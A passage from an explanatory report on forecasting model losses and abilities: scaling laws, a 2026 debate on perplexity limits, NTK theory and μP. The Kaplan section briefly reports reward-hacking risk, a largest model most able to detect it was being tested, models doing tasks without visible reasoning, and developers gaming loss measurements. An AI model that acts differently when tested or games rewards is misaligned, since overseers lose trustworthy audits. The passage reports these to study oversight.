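| 10²³ (forecast) | 0.885 | 65.9% | 56.0% |

The two curves differ by at most 0.2 percentage points on the small models but by ten points at 10²³ FLOP. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the small models' scores by about 1.4 points, so the laboratory can't use them to tell which curve is right.

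Errors in the first step grow in the same way. At 10²¹ FLOP, lowering x by 3 per cent would raise accuracy on the first curve by about one percentage point. At 10²³ FLOP, where the curve is steep, the same change would raise accuracy from 66 to 72 per cent, and a 3 per cent increase in x would lower it to 60 per cent.

The laboratory could fit the second step by including models that are already further up the curve, perhaps ones that other developers trained. It would then have to assume that its own large model will follow the same sigmoid. This auxiliary assumption can fail because accuracy also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, which x doesn't measure.

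### GPT-4's coding forecast

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of an ability for GPT-4, and described it in the same 2023 technical report as its loss forecast. The benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A computer marks each answer by running the code, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted the formula

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

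where C is compute and α and k are fitted constants. If the left side falls from 2.3 to 0.7, the typical pass rate rises from about 10 to 50 per cent. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it reports that it registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began.

The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

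Researchers left some problems out because the formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, and if a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, estimating that rate takes tens of thousands of attempts. But a developer worried about a dangerous ability usually wants to predict performance on tasks that its small models almost never manage. The forecast is good evidence that pass rates on fairly easy problems scale smoothly, but much weaker evidence about abilities that have not yet appeared. Like OpenAI's loss forecast, it became public only after the result.

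The same report includes a task on which extrapolating from earlier models would have predicted the wrong direction of change. In Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and its outcome, and has to judge whether the bet was a good decision given what the person knew at the time. Several generations of models had got worse at this as they grew, because they increasingly judged the decision by its outcome, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

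### Observational scaling laws

Few researchers can afford to train a family of models just to fit a curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that other people had already trained. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. (A family is a set of models that a developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes.)

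The scores were highly redundant. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together for about 97 per cent. The first is roughly an average of all the tests, the second gives extra weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

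Within a model family, the components rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, though families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. A sigmoid then converts a weighted sum of the components into a score on a harder task. Since the components come from test scores, researchers can place a model such as GPT-4 on the curve without knowing its compute. Ruan and colleagues report that they could predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also predicted some abilities that seem to appear suddenly, using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

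Those tests used models that already existed, so the team could have tried several analyses before settling on one. They therefore preregistered their fitted scaling laws and promised to report how accurate the laws were on future models. This is a stronger commitment than promising to repeat the analysis, because publishing a formula with its constants fixes the prediction for every later model.

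But the method can predict a new model's score on the harder task only after the model has taken the standard tests. Once a model exists, a developer can use the method to save on expensive evaluations. To forecast a model that nobody has trained, the developer must also predict its components from compute. This works only if the new model turns compute into ability as efficiently as its predecessors, and developers are constantly trying to improve that efficiency.

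### How often the method works

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the two-step method on larger models in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. Their "ladder" of small models used about 1 per cent of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 4 trillion and 5 trillion tokens respectively. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. On four other tasks, the average error was 6.9 points. The tasks that were harder to forecast were often ones on which scores varied widely from one saved copy of a model to the next, so a forecaster could have partly known in advance which predictions to trust.

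Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, where "downstream" tasks are those a model is used for after its training to predict text. They re-examined published data on 46 tasks and found that performance scaled predictably on only 18. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to fit. Small changes to the set-up, such as which text researchers used for training or for measuring the loss, could also change the trend completely.

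This is a serious problem for the evidence supporting ability forecasts, because researchers who choose their tasks after seeing which ones scale well can report low errors even if most tasks are unpredictable. A preregistered list of tasks would prevent that and show how many tasks the forecaster declined to predict. The 39 per cent figure is still not a general success rate for forecasts, because it depends on which tasks the original researchers included, and many of their models were small enough to score close to chance on hard tests.

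In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) dropped the intermediate score and fitted a power law directly to the logarithm of accuracy. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. The direct fit extrapolated better than the two-step method, in which an error in the first step carries over into the second.

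In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed formulas with a neural network trained to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.04 percentage points, compared with 3.29 for a sigmoid. Because the network needs data from part of the model's own training run, it cannot make a forecast before the run starts.

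The forecasts most relevant to safety may be those in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated capability boundaries, the scores that only the best few models reach with a given amount of training compute. They fitted the boundaries to older models and checked them on newer ones. Most stayed the same, but the boundary for mathematical reasoning kept rising. A policy that exempted models below some amount of compute because none could do advanced mathematics would have become outdated, though a similar policy based on other abilities might have held.

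### The proposals to limit perplexity

The relation between loss and ability became a policy question in late 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.25 is a perplexity of about 9.5. A model with that perplexity is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine or ten equally likely tokens.

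Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can better understand and monitor their models. He did not say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not say who would check that developers complied.

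The case for perplexity is that it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and, unlike most benchmarks, does not reach a maximum score. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. They might also use it to anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test.

OpenAI published the scores of 13 models on a private sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Some of this acceleration could be an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports doubts about whether OpenAI corrected for a change of tokeniser and notes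 that the sample of code was small, but he thinks the acceleration is probably real.

Pachocki also predicts further "transformative capabilities" as losses on this sample reach about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, reaching 0.70 would take about two and a half months and reaching 0.68 about four months. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half and reaching 0.68 nearly two and a half years.

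The prediction is public and dated, and it gives a range of losses. But "transformative" has no scoring rule, so there is probably no outcome that everyone would accept as a failure. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The public record seems to support him. The forecast of GPT-4's coding performance came closest, but it covered one benchmark and used compute instead of loss.

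### Kaplan's figures

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing the losses of his company's models. His 2020 scaling law had misjudged the best model size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. But he objects to basing a limit on it.

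His main evidence compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table gives some of the figures from the fullest account of his article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The two companies measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

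| Model | Developer | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
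| Unreleased model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the benchmark score rose by 22 points, mostly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower score. A safety limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A safety limit needs an upper bound because it must guarantee that permitted models can't do certain things.

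The relation looks much better over a short period. 机器之心 gives both numbers for six other Claude models from 2026, including two unreleased ones. A straight line through those six predicts a score of about 185 for the November model, which actually scored 186.3. But the same line gives 157 for a loss of 0.279, and the three Claude Sonnet models with that loss scored between 130 and 140.5. So loss predicts ability fairly well while a developer's later training stays much the same, and badly when that training changes. (The line is a postdiction, and seven models from one company are not many.)

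Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their losses look worse. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train the model on a different objective, without weakening the finished product. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be very capable yet have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. They still favour the limit because they think auditors would notice the worst tricks and could improve the rules over time.

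The third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Faults in the reward can train a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. He cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training together. Misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 in the smallest model to 3.10, 2.79 and then 2.67 in the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because the largest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. He also concedes that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

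### Forecasts that a limit would need

A limit on perplexity depends on a prediction that permitted models will lack certain abilities, or that people will be able to monitor them. Neither company has yet stated this prediction in a form that could be proven wrong.

Loss is easier to forecast than benchmark scores. Marin has forecast it to within 1 per cent before launching a training run, and at OpenAI's recent rate of progress, a 1 per cent improvement takes less than three weeks. Here too, a loss below the forecast would have to count as a miss.

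The harder forecast is an upper bound on ability. For a given loss, a developer could register the highest score it expects on named tests after the heaviest reinforcement learning anyone is likely to apply, along with its probability of being wrong. Any model with at least that loss and a higher score would falsify the bound. OpenAI's figures suggest that someone setting a bound after seeing GPT-4o would have had to allow for 22 more points for it to hold for o3, and a bound that loose might be too weak to justify the limit.

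If the first threshold is to depend on monitoring, as Altman and Brockman want, developers also need to forecast how well monitoring will work. They could predict the share of a fixed set of tasks that the next model will complete without visible reasoning. OpenAI has found that this share rises as loss falls, so it could extrapolate that trend.

These forecasts would need validity checks to guard against the tricks Kaplan describes. An outside body could hold the test text, fix the tokeniser, and check that the developer had finished pretraining normally before it measured the loss. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily. Kaplan's own view also needs testing, which Anthropic could do by registering, before it audits its next group of models, how much less misaligned it expects the larger ones to be and how it will correct for models that recognise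 the audit.

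## The neural tangent kernel and networks that learn features

The forecasts of loss and ability described so far came almost entirely from curves fitted to existing models. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) led to a more ambitious theory, which calculates a network's error on new data from its architecture, the data and the task, with no constants to fit. Its predictions were very accurate for one kind of network and inaccurate for the kind that people use. Its proponents had to decide how to respond to these failures, which makes the theory a good case for applying Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research.

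### From a network to a kernel

A network with weights θ turns an input x into an output f(x; θ). Close to the starting weights θ₀, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) contains, for each weight, the rate at which the output for x changes as that weight changes. The approximation omits all terms with squares or products of the weight changes. The result is linear in the weights but can still be a very complicated function of x.

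The NTK measures how similar two inputs are by multiplying their gradients entry by entry and adding up the products:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Suppose a network has only two weights, and the gradient is (1, 2) for input x and (3, 0) for input x′. Then K(x, x′) is 3 and K(x, x) is 5. If the output for x is 1 too low and the learning rate is 0.1, a training step on x changes the weights by (0.1, 0.2). This raises the output for x by 0.5 and the output for x′ by 0.3, which are 0.1 times the two kernel values. If training continues until the output for x is exactly right, the output for x′ will have risen by 0.6 in total.

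The same thing happens with n training examples. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, consider training that reduces the squared error in very small steps. If u is the list of the network's outputs on the training examples and y the list of correct answers, then

du/dt = −H(u − y)

where H is the n × n table of kernel values between the training examples. This equation holds for any network, but H normally changes as the weights change. If H stays fixed and the outputs start at zero, the trained network computes

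f(x) = k(x) · H⁻¹y

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training example. With one example, this gives the 0.6 above. Statisticians already knew the formula as kernel regression, a method that needs no gradual training because a computer can fill in the table and solve the equations directly. So as long as K stays fixed, theorists can study kernel regression instead of the network.

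### Why infinite width freezes the kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that K does stay fixed when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and a single number as input:

f(x) = (1/√m) × Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢx)

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the weights aᵢ and wᵢ start as random numbers of size about 1. Each weight's entry in the gradient has size about 1/√m. The kernel sums products of two such entries, so it is an average over the m neurons. By the law of large numbers, it hardly depends on the random starting weights when m is large.

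Suppose training has to change the output by 1. If each weight moves by about 1/√m, it changes the output by about 1/m, and m such changes in the same direction add up to 1. With 100 neurons, each weight moves by about 0.1, and with 10,000 neurons by about 0.01. The weights started at about 1, so the kernel of the wider network changes by at most about 1 per cent. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) states that, for a network like this one, the kernel keeps an ordinary size as m goes to infinity, while its rate of change goes to zero.

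The result depends on the factor 1/√m. With the more usual way of scaling the weights, the starting kernel grows without limit as the network gets wider, according to the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022). The result also requires a wide enough network. Arora and colleagues proved a version for finite networks, but the width they require grows with the number of training examples, and practical networks usually have far fewer neurons per layer than training examples. Anyone who applies the theory to a practical network therefore relies on the auxiliary assumption that the result still holds at widths the proofs do not cover.

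### From the kernel to the test error

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived equations for how the error of kernel regression falls as the number of training examples grows. They reached the same equations in two ways, by adding examples one at a time and by using a method from statistical physics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, later found a simpler derivation and put the equations in the form used here.

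Any kernel splits the possible target functions into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions or modes. Each mode has an eigenvalue λᵢ, and kernel regression learns modes with large eigenvalues from fewer examples. For images, these are usually simple functions of broad features, while intricate combinations of details have small eigenvalues. The learnability of a mode is the fraction of it that the method recovers on average:

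Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

The threshold κ is the same for all modes. A mode with an eigenvalue far above κ is almost fully learned, and one far below it is hardly learned at all. The number of training examples n determines κ through

n = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ

where δ is an optional penalty that discourages the method from fitting the training data too closely. Only one positive value of κ satisfies the equation. When δ is zero, the learnabilities add up to exactly n, so each new example adds one unit of learnability for the modes to share. If the target contains an amount vᵢ of each mode and the answers contain random noise of variance ε², the predicted test error is

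E = n / (n − Σ Lᵢ²) × (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²)

The sum in the second factor is the part of the target that the method fails to learn. The first factor is always above 1 and accounts for overfitting.

Suppose a kernel has three modes, with eigenvalues 57, 12 and 1, and the noise and δ are zero. With two examples, κ = 3 solves the equation, because 57/60 + 12/15 + 1/4 = 2. The table gives the predicted error for three possible targets, each a single mode. A model that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.

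| Examples | κ | Learnabilities | Error, target is mode 1 | Error, target is mode 2 | Error, target is mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 28.3 | 0.67, 0.30, 0.03 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The derivation assumes many modes, so these numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. In the last column, where the target is mode 3, the first two examples surprisingly make the error worse than having no data, because the method fits them with the modes it learns more readily. Simon, Dickens and colleagues derived the condition for this and confirmed it by experiment. They also suggest building small problems for safety research in which a kernel method could learn either the intended function or a simpler undesirable one, and calculating which it will learn. In the table, if mode 3 were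 the intended function, two examples would leave the method relying mostly on modes 1 and 2.

### Risky numbers without a prior record

These are risky predictions in Popper's sense. Once someone has chosen the network, the data and the task, the equations have no free parameters to adjust for a better fit, and they predict the whole curve of error against the number of training examples.

The alternatives also predicted poorly. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) tested an older approach that estimates error from the overall size of the fitted weights. Across five combinations of network and dataset, its estimates correlated negatively with the true error (−0.48 to −0.79), so it tended to predict improvement where performance got worse. In terms of Meehl's index, background knowledge left a wide range of outcomes open.

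But the theorists don't seem to have recorded any of these numbers publicly before the experiments. Each team published its predictions and measurements in the same paper, so outsiders can't tell how many networks or datasets it tried first. As with Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit, the lack of adjustable constants gives much of the assurance that a dated record would otherwise give. Einstein could not choose which planet to explain, but these teams could choose their networks and datasets, so their evidence is weaker in that respect.

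Calculating the learning curve for real images also requires labelled data, because the theorist needs to know how much of each mode the target contains. For their test on handwritten digits, Bordelon and colleagues computed the modes and the target from all 8,000 images, including those later used for testing. Their theory then correctly gave the error after training on any smaller number of them. This tests the equations, but it is a prediction only in a limited sense, because someone facing a new task would not yet have all the labels.

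### How the learning curves did

On artificial data, theory and experiment agreed very closely. Bordelon and colleagues predicted that a network learns patterns in stages, and that each stage needs roughly as many examples as there are patterns of that complexity. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 30 dimensions, there are 30 linear patterns, 464 quadratic ones and about 40,000 fourth-degree ones. In one experiment, a four-layer network with 500 neurons per hidden layer began to learn a quadratic target only after about 200 examples, and made no progress on a fourth-degree target over the range tested. The theoretical curves matched both results.

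Simon, Dickens and colleagues found that the theory agreed well with results from networks of width 500, both on artificial problems and on pairs of classes from the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment, the theory still worked at width 20. So the infinite-width limit can be a good guide to narrow networks on small, simple tasks.

Wei and colleagues moved to larger networks, with between 18 and 101 layers, most of which other people had already trained on a large image collection. They calculated each network's kernel from its current weights and used it for kernel regression on a new task. To predict the test error they used a formula from 1978, generalised cross-validation, which needs only the training data:

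predicted test error = training error / (average of λ / (λ + λ̂ᵢ))²

Here λ is the penalty on large weights and the λ̂ᵢ are eigenvalues measured on the training examples. If the average is 0.2, the predicted test error is 25 times the training error. Over 90 per cent of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. Wei and colleagues also proved that the formula works whenever the data satisfy a condition from random matrix theory, but they could check this only indirectly.

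Their formula also gave reasonable values for the rate at which error falls with more data. If error is proportional to n^(−α), both the measured α and the formula's α were 0.124 for CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. The measured α was 0.162 for CIFAR-10 and 0.166 for the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, while the formula gave 0.182 and 0.192. These last two differences are sizable. For CIFAR-10, halving the error takes about 72 times as much data at the measured α, but only about 45 times as much at the formula's value.

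*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to compute a kernel table. The team started from the data's covariance, which describes how the pixel values vary together, and found the directions in which the images vary most. If the variances along two of these directions are γ₁ and γ₂, a linear pattern along the first has eigenvalue c₁γ₁, and the product of the linear patterns along both has eigenvalue c₂γ₁γ₂. The constants c₁ and c₂ come from the form of the kernel. With these eigenvalues and a measured decomposition of the target, the team predicted learning curves on CIFAR-5m, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet.

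Karkada and colleagues call their rule for the eigenvalues a falsifiable claim that may hold well or poorly in a given setting, and they looked for settings where it breaks. The rule fails when the kernel is too narrow, and for some kernels when the data have too few effective dimensions. It also gets worse as the data become less like a bell curve, so it works better on photographs than on handwritten digits or tables of numbers. A preregistration could turn limits like these into validity gates. According to the paper's contribution statement, one author guessed the rule and ran preliminary experiments, which led to conjectures that the team later proved for idealised data.

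### Where real networks differ from their kernels

All of these results concern the error of kernel regression or of networks that behave like it. Arora and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks behave like it too. They found an efficient way to calculate the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, the standard type for images. They then compared this kernel with finite networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The finite networks had 1,024 channels per layer, and the team turned off common additions such as data augmentation to make the comparison fair. A network with "pooling" averages over all positions in the image before giving its answer.

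| Layers | Network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel reached 77.4 per cent, about ten points better than any earlier method using only a fixed kernel. But as a prediction of finite networks' accuracy, the kernel's accuracy was often wrong by five points or more, and not always in the same direction. The three-layer network without pooling never fitted its training data completely, so that row is a poor comparison. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by more than 15 points but barely changed the kernel's. The theory therefore missed most of the benefit of depth, which is a large part of what a theory of deep learning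 should explain.

Comparing accuracies at one dataset size can mislead, because a different method may do better with more data. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared how fast the error falls as the data grow. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses and measured the exponent α of this decline for the network, the kernel of the same finite network at its starting weights, and the infinite-width kernel.

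| Method | Exponent α | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Finite network's starting kernel | 0.185 | about 42 times |

To give the theory a fair test, the team scaled the weights as the NTK proofs require and trained all three with the same optimiser settings, so that they would have agreed at infinite width. It then varied the set-up, and the network's exponent stayed well above the kernel's in every variation. The network's exponent was 0.276 at width 16 and 0.279 at width 1,024. It was 0.333 with triple the learning rate and 0.262 with a tenth of it.

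Vyas and colleagues found support for one part of the theory. If a network becomes equivalent to its kernel at infinite width, and the kernel performs worse, then widening the network must eventually hurt its performance. With the number of examples fixed, the network's error first fell as they widened it, then rose towards the kernel's error, as the theory predicts. The best networks are far from the infinite-width limit.

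Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain when networks should have a large advantage. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 dimensions and vary equally in all of them, but the target is a quadratic function of just one. A kernel that treats all directions alike has to learn every quadratic pattern at the same rate, which takes roughly half a million examples. A network can find the one direction that matters and ignore the rest. The kernel's disadvantage is much smaller if the inputs vary mostly along a few directions that include the relevant one. This explains why earlier comparisons conflicted. Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the explanation by altering the training data in ways that hurt kernel methods much more than networks.

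In a safety argument, this error would make a model look safer than it is. A developer who used the kernel theory to argue that a model has seen too few examples to learn some harmful skill would overestimate how many it needs, perhaps by a very large factor.

### Lazy networks and the other limit

After these failures, theorists narrowed the claim. They now apply NTK theory only to "lazy" networks, whose weights and internal representations barely change during training. Other networks, called "rich" or feature-learning networks, learn features, meaning that their internal representations change during training. The NTK limit leaves out this change.

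Laziness can be measured without looking at the test error, by checking how far the weights or the kernel moved. Without such a check, a theorist could label any network that doesn't fit the theory as not lazy. Laziness can also be switched on and off by scaling the network's output. Simon and colleagues, in their 2026 review of deep learning theory, repeat an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiply the network's output by 30, its weights hardly move even though the loss falls. When they multiply the output by 0.1 instead, the weights grow and line up with the three neurons.

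The same change, applied to infinite networks, gives a different limit. Replace the factor 1/√m in the one-layer network with 1/m:

f(x) = (1/m) × Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢx)

If each weight moved by only 1/√m, the output would now change by about 1/√m, which vanishes as the width m grows. To change the output by 1, each weight has to move by about 1, which is as large as its starting value. Training therefore changes what the neurons respond to, however wide the network is. Several groups studied this limit for networks with one hidden layer at about the time Jacot and colleagues published the NTK. By 2021, theorists including Greg Yang and Edward Hu had extended it to deep networks, and Yang and Hu's version became the Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP.

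### μP and the learning rate

μP is a set of rules for how the starting weights and learning rates should depend on width. Its main practical prediction is that the best learning rate for a narrow network is also the best for a wide one. The outline of the argument needs only some counting.

A neuron in a hidden layer of width m receives m inputs of size about 1, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. The weights are random at the start, so the terms mostly cancel and their sum grows only as √m. Starting weights of size 1/√m therefore keep the sum at about 1.

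The changes that training makes to a neuron's weights add up instead of cancelling. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so every weight's change pushes the neuron's total in the same direction. With Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, each step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes the neuron's total by about 0.1 at width 100, but by about 10 at width 10,000, which would wreck the network. To keep the change at 0.1, the wider network needs a learning rate 100 times smaller in its hidden layers.

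μP builds this in by dividing a base learning rate by the width in the hidden layers. Similar counting gives the rules for the other layers. The first layer's learning rate does not depend on width, because the number of raw inputs doesn't grow, and the output weights start at about 1/m instead of 1/√m. "Maximal" refers to the fact that every layer changes as much as it can without blowing up as the width increases.

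With these rules, a training step has about the same effect at any width, and whole training runs become more alike as networks get wider. A graph of final loss against base learning rate should therefore settle into a fixed curve, with its lowest point at a fixed learning rate. The argument doesn't show how wide the small network must be for its curve to be close to the limit. It also assumes that small differences between widths don't build up over a long run.

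Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested the prediction in *Tensor Programs V*. They extended the rules from plain gradient descent to Adam, then trained transformers, the standard type of language model, at widths from 128 to 8,192 with many learning rates. Under the usual scaling, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider, while under μP it stayed nearly constant. They also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than OpenAI's published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used only 7 per cent as much compute as the large training run.

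The sweep over widths tests the prediction directly, because the best learning rate could have changed with width. The 6.7-billion-parameter run shows that the transferred settings were good, but not that they were the best, since nobody tried many learning rates at that size. Anyone who uses the method already has to commit to a learning rate before the large run starts, so it would take little extra effort to register that rate, along with a tolerance such as a factor of two and a few runs at other rates to check it.

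*An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) later tested transformers with up to 10 billion parameters and found that transfer worked in most of the important cases but failed in some, depending on details of the model and its training. Models also grow in ways other than width. Simon and colleagues describe two competing rules for deeper networks, which multiply each layer's contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth. In transformers the two rules lead to different kinds of solution, and theorists do not yet know which large-depth limit matters more. Mixture-of-experts models add further choices, such as the number and size of the experts. The argument from width also doesn't give the best learning rate for a longer run or a larger batch, which may be why Marin's engineers still relied on a fitted formula for those.

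### Progress or retreat

Restricting the NTK theory to lazy networks preserved its equations, but only by giving up the claim that it describes most networks people train. The restriction led to no new predictions.

The feature-learning limit was progress in Lakatos's sense. It made a prediction that was unexpected, because developers were used to lowering the learning rate as their models grew, and that mostly turned out true. Theorists began studying the limit before Vyas and colleagues measured the NTK's failures, so they did not invent it to explain those failures away. It also kept the earlier successes, since the same framework gives the lazy limit when the output is scaled differently.

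But μP predicts much less than the kernel theory was meant to. It predicts which learning rate will give the lowest loss, but not how low that loss will be. No one has yet derived the test error of a large feature-learning network from its architecture and data, as Bordelon and colleagues did for kernels. Karkada and colleagues may have found a starting point. They trained small feature-learning networks on single patterns and found that the networks learned them in the order of the kernel's eigenvalues. A pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to learn in a lazy network, but it took only about 10 times as long in these networks. This result is experimental and has yet to be derived from theory.

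## Three theories that predict a number without fitting it

Theorists have made more progress on some other properties of networks that learn features. Three theories concern the curvature of the loss during training, the rate at which the loss falls with more text, and the complexity of what a network has learned. Each predicts a number without fitting it to the result, but they differ in whether anyone knew the result before the theory predicted it.

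### The edge of stability

Gradient descent, the simplest training method, moves the weights downhill by the learning rate η times the gradient. Suppose that there is one weight x and that the loss is ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, so each step turns x into

x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

If S is below 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS is between −1 and 1, and x shrinks towards the minimum. If S is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With a learning rate η of 0.02, the threshold 2/η is 100. At a curvature S of 90, the factor is −0.8, and after ten steps x is about a tenth of its original size. At 110, the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps x is about six times its original size.

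The loss of a real network curves by different amounts in different directions, and theorists call the largest curvature the sharpness. Textbook analyses assumed the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training, where η is the learning rate, because above that value the weights should diverge.

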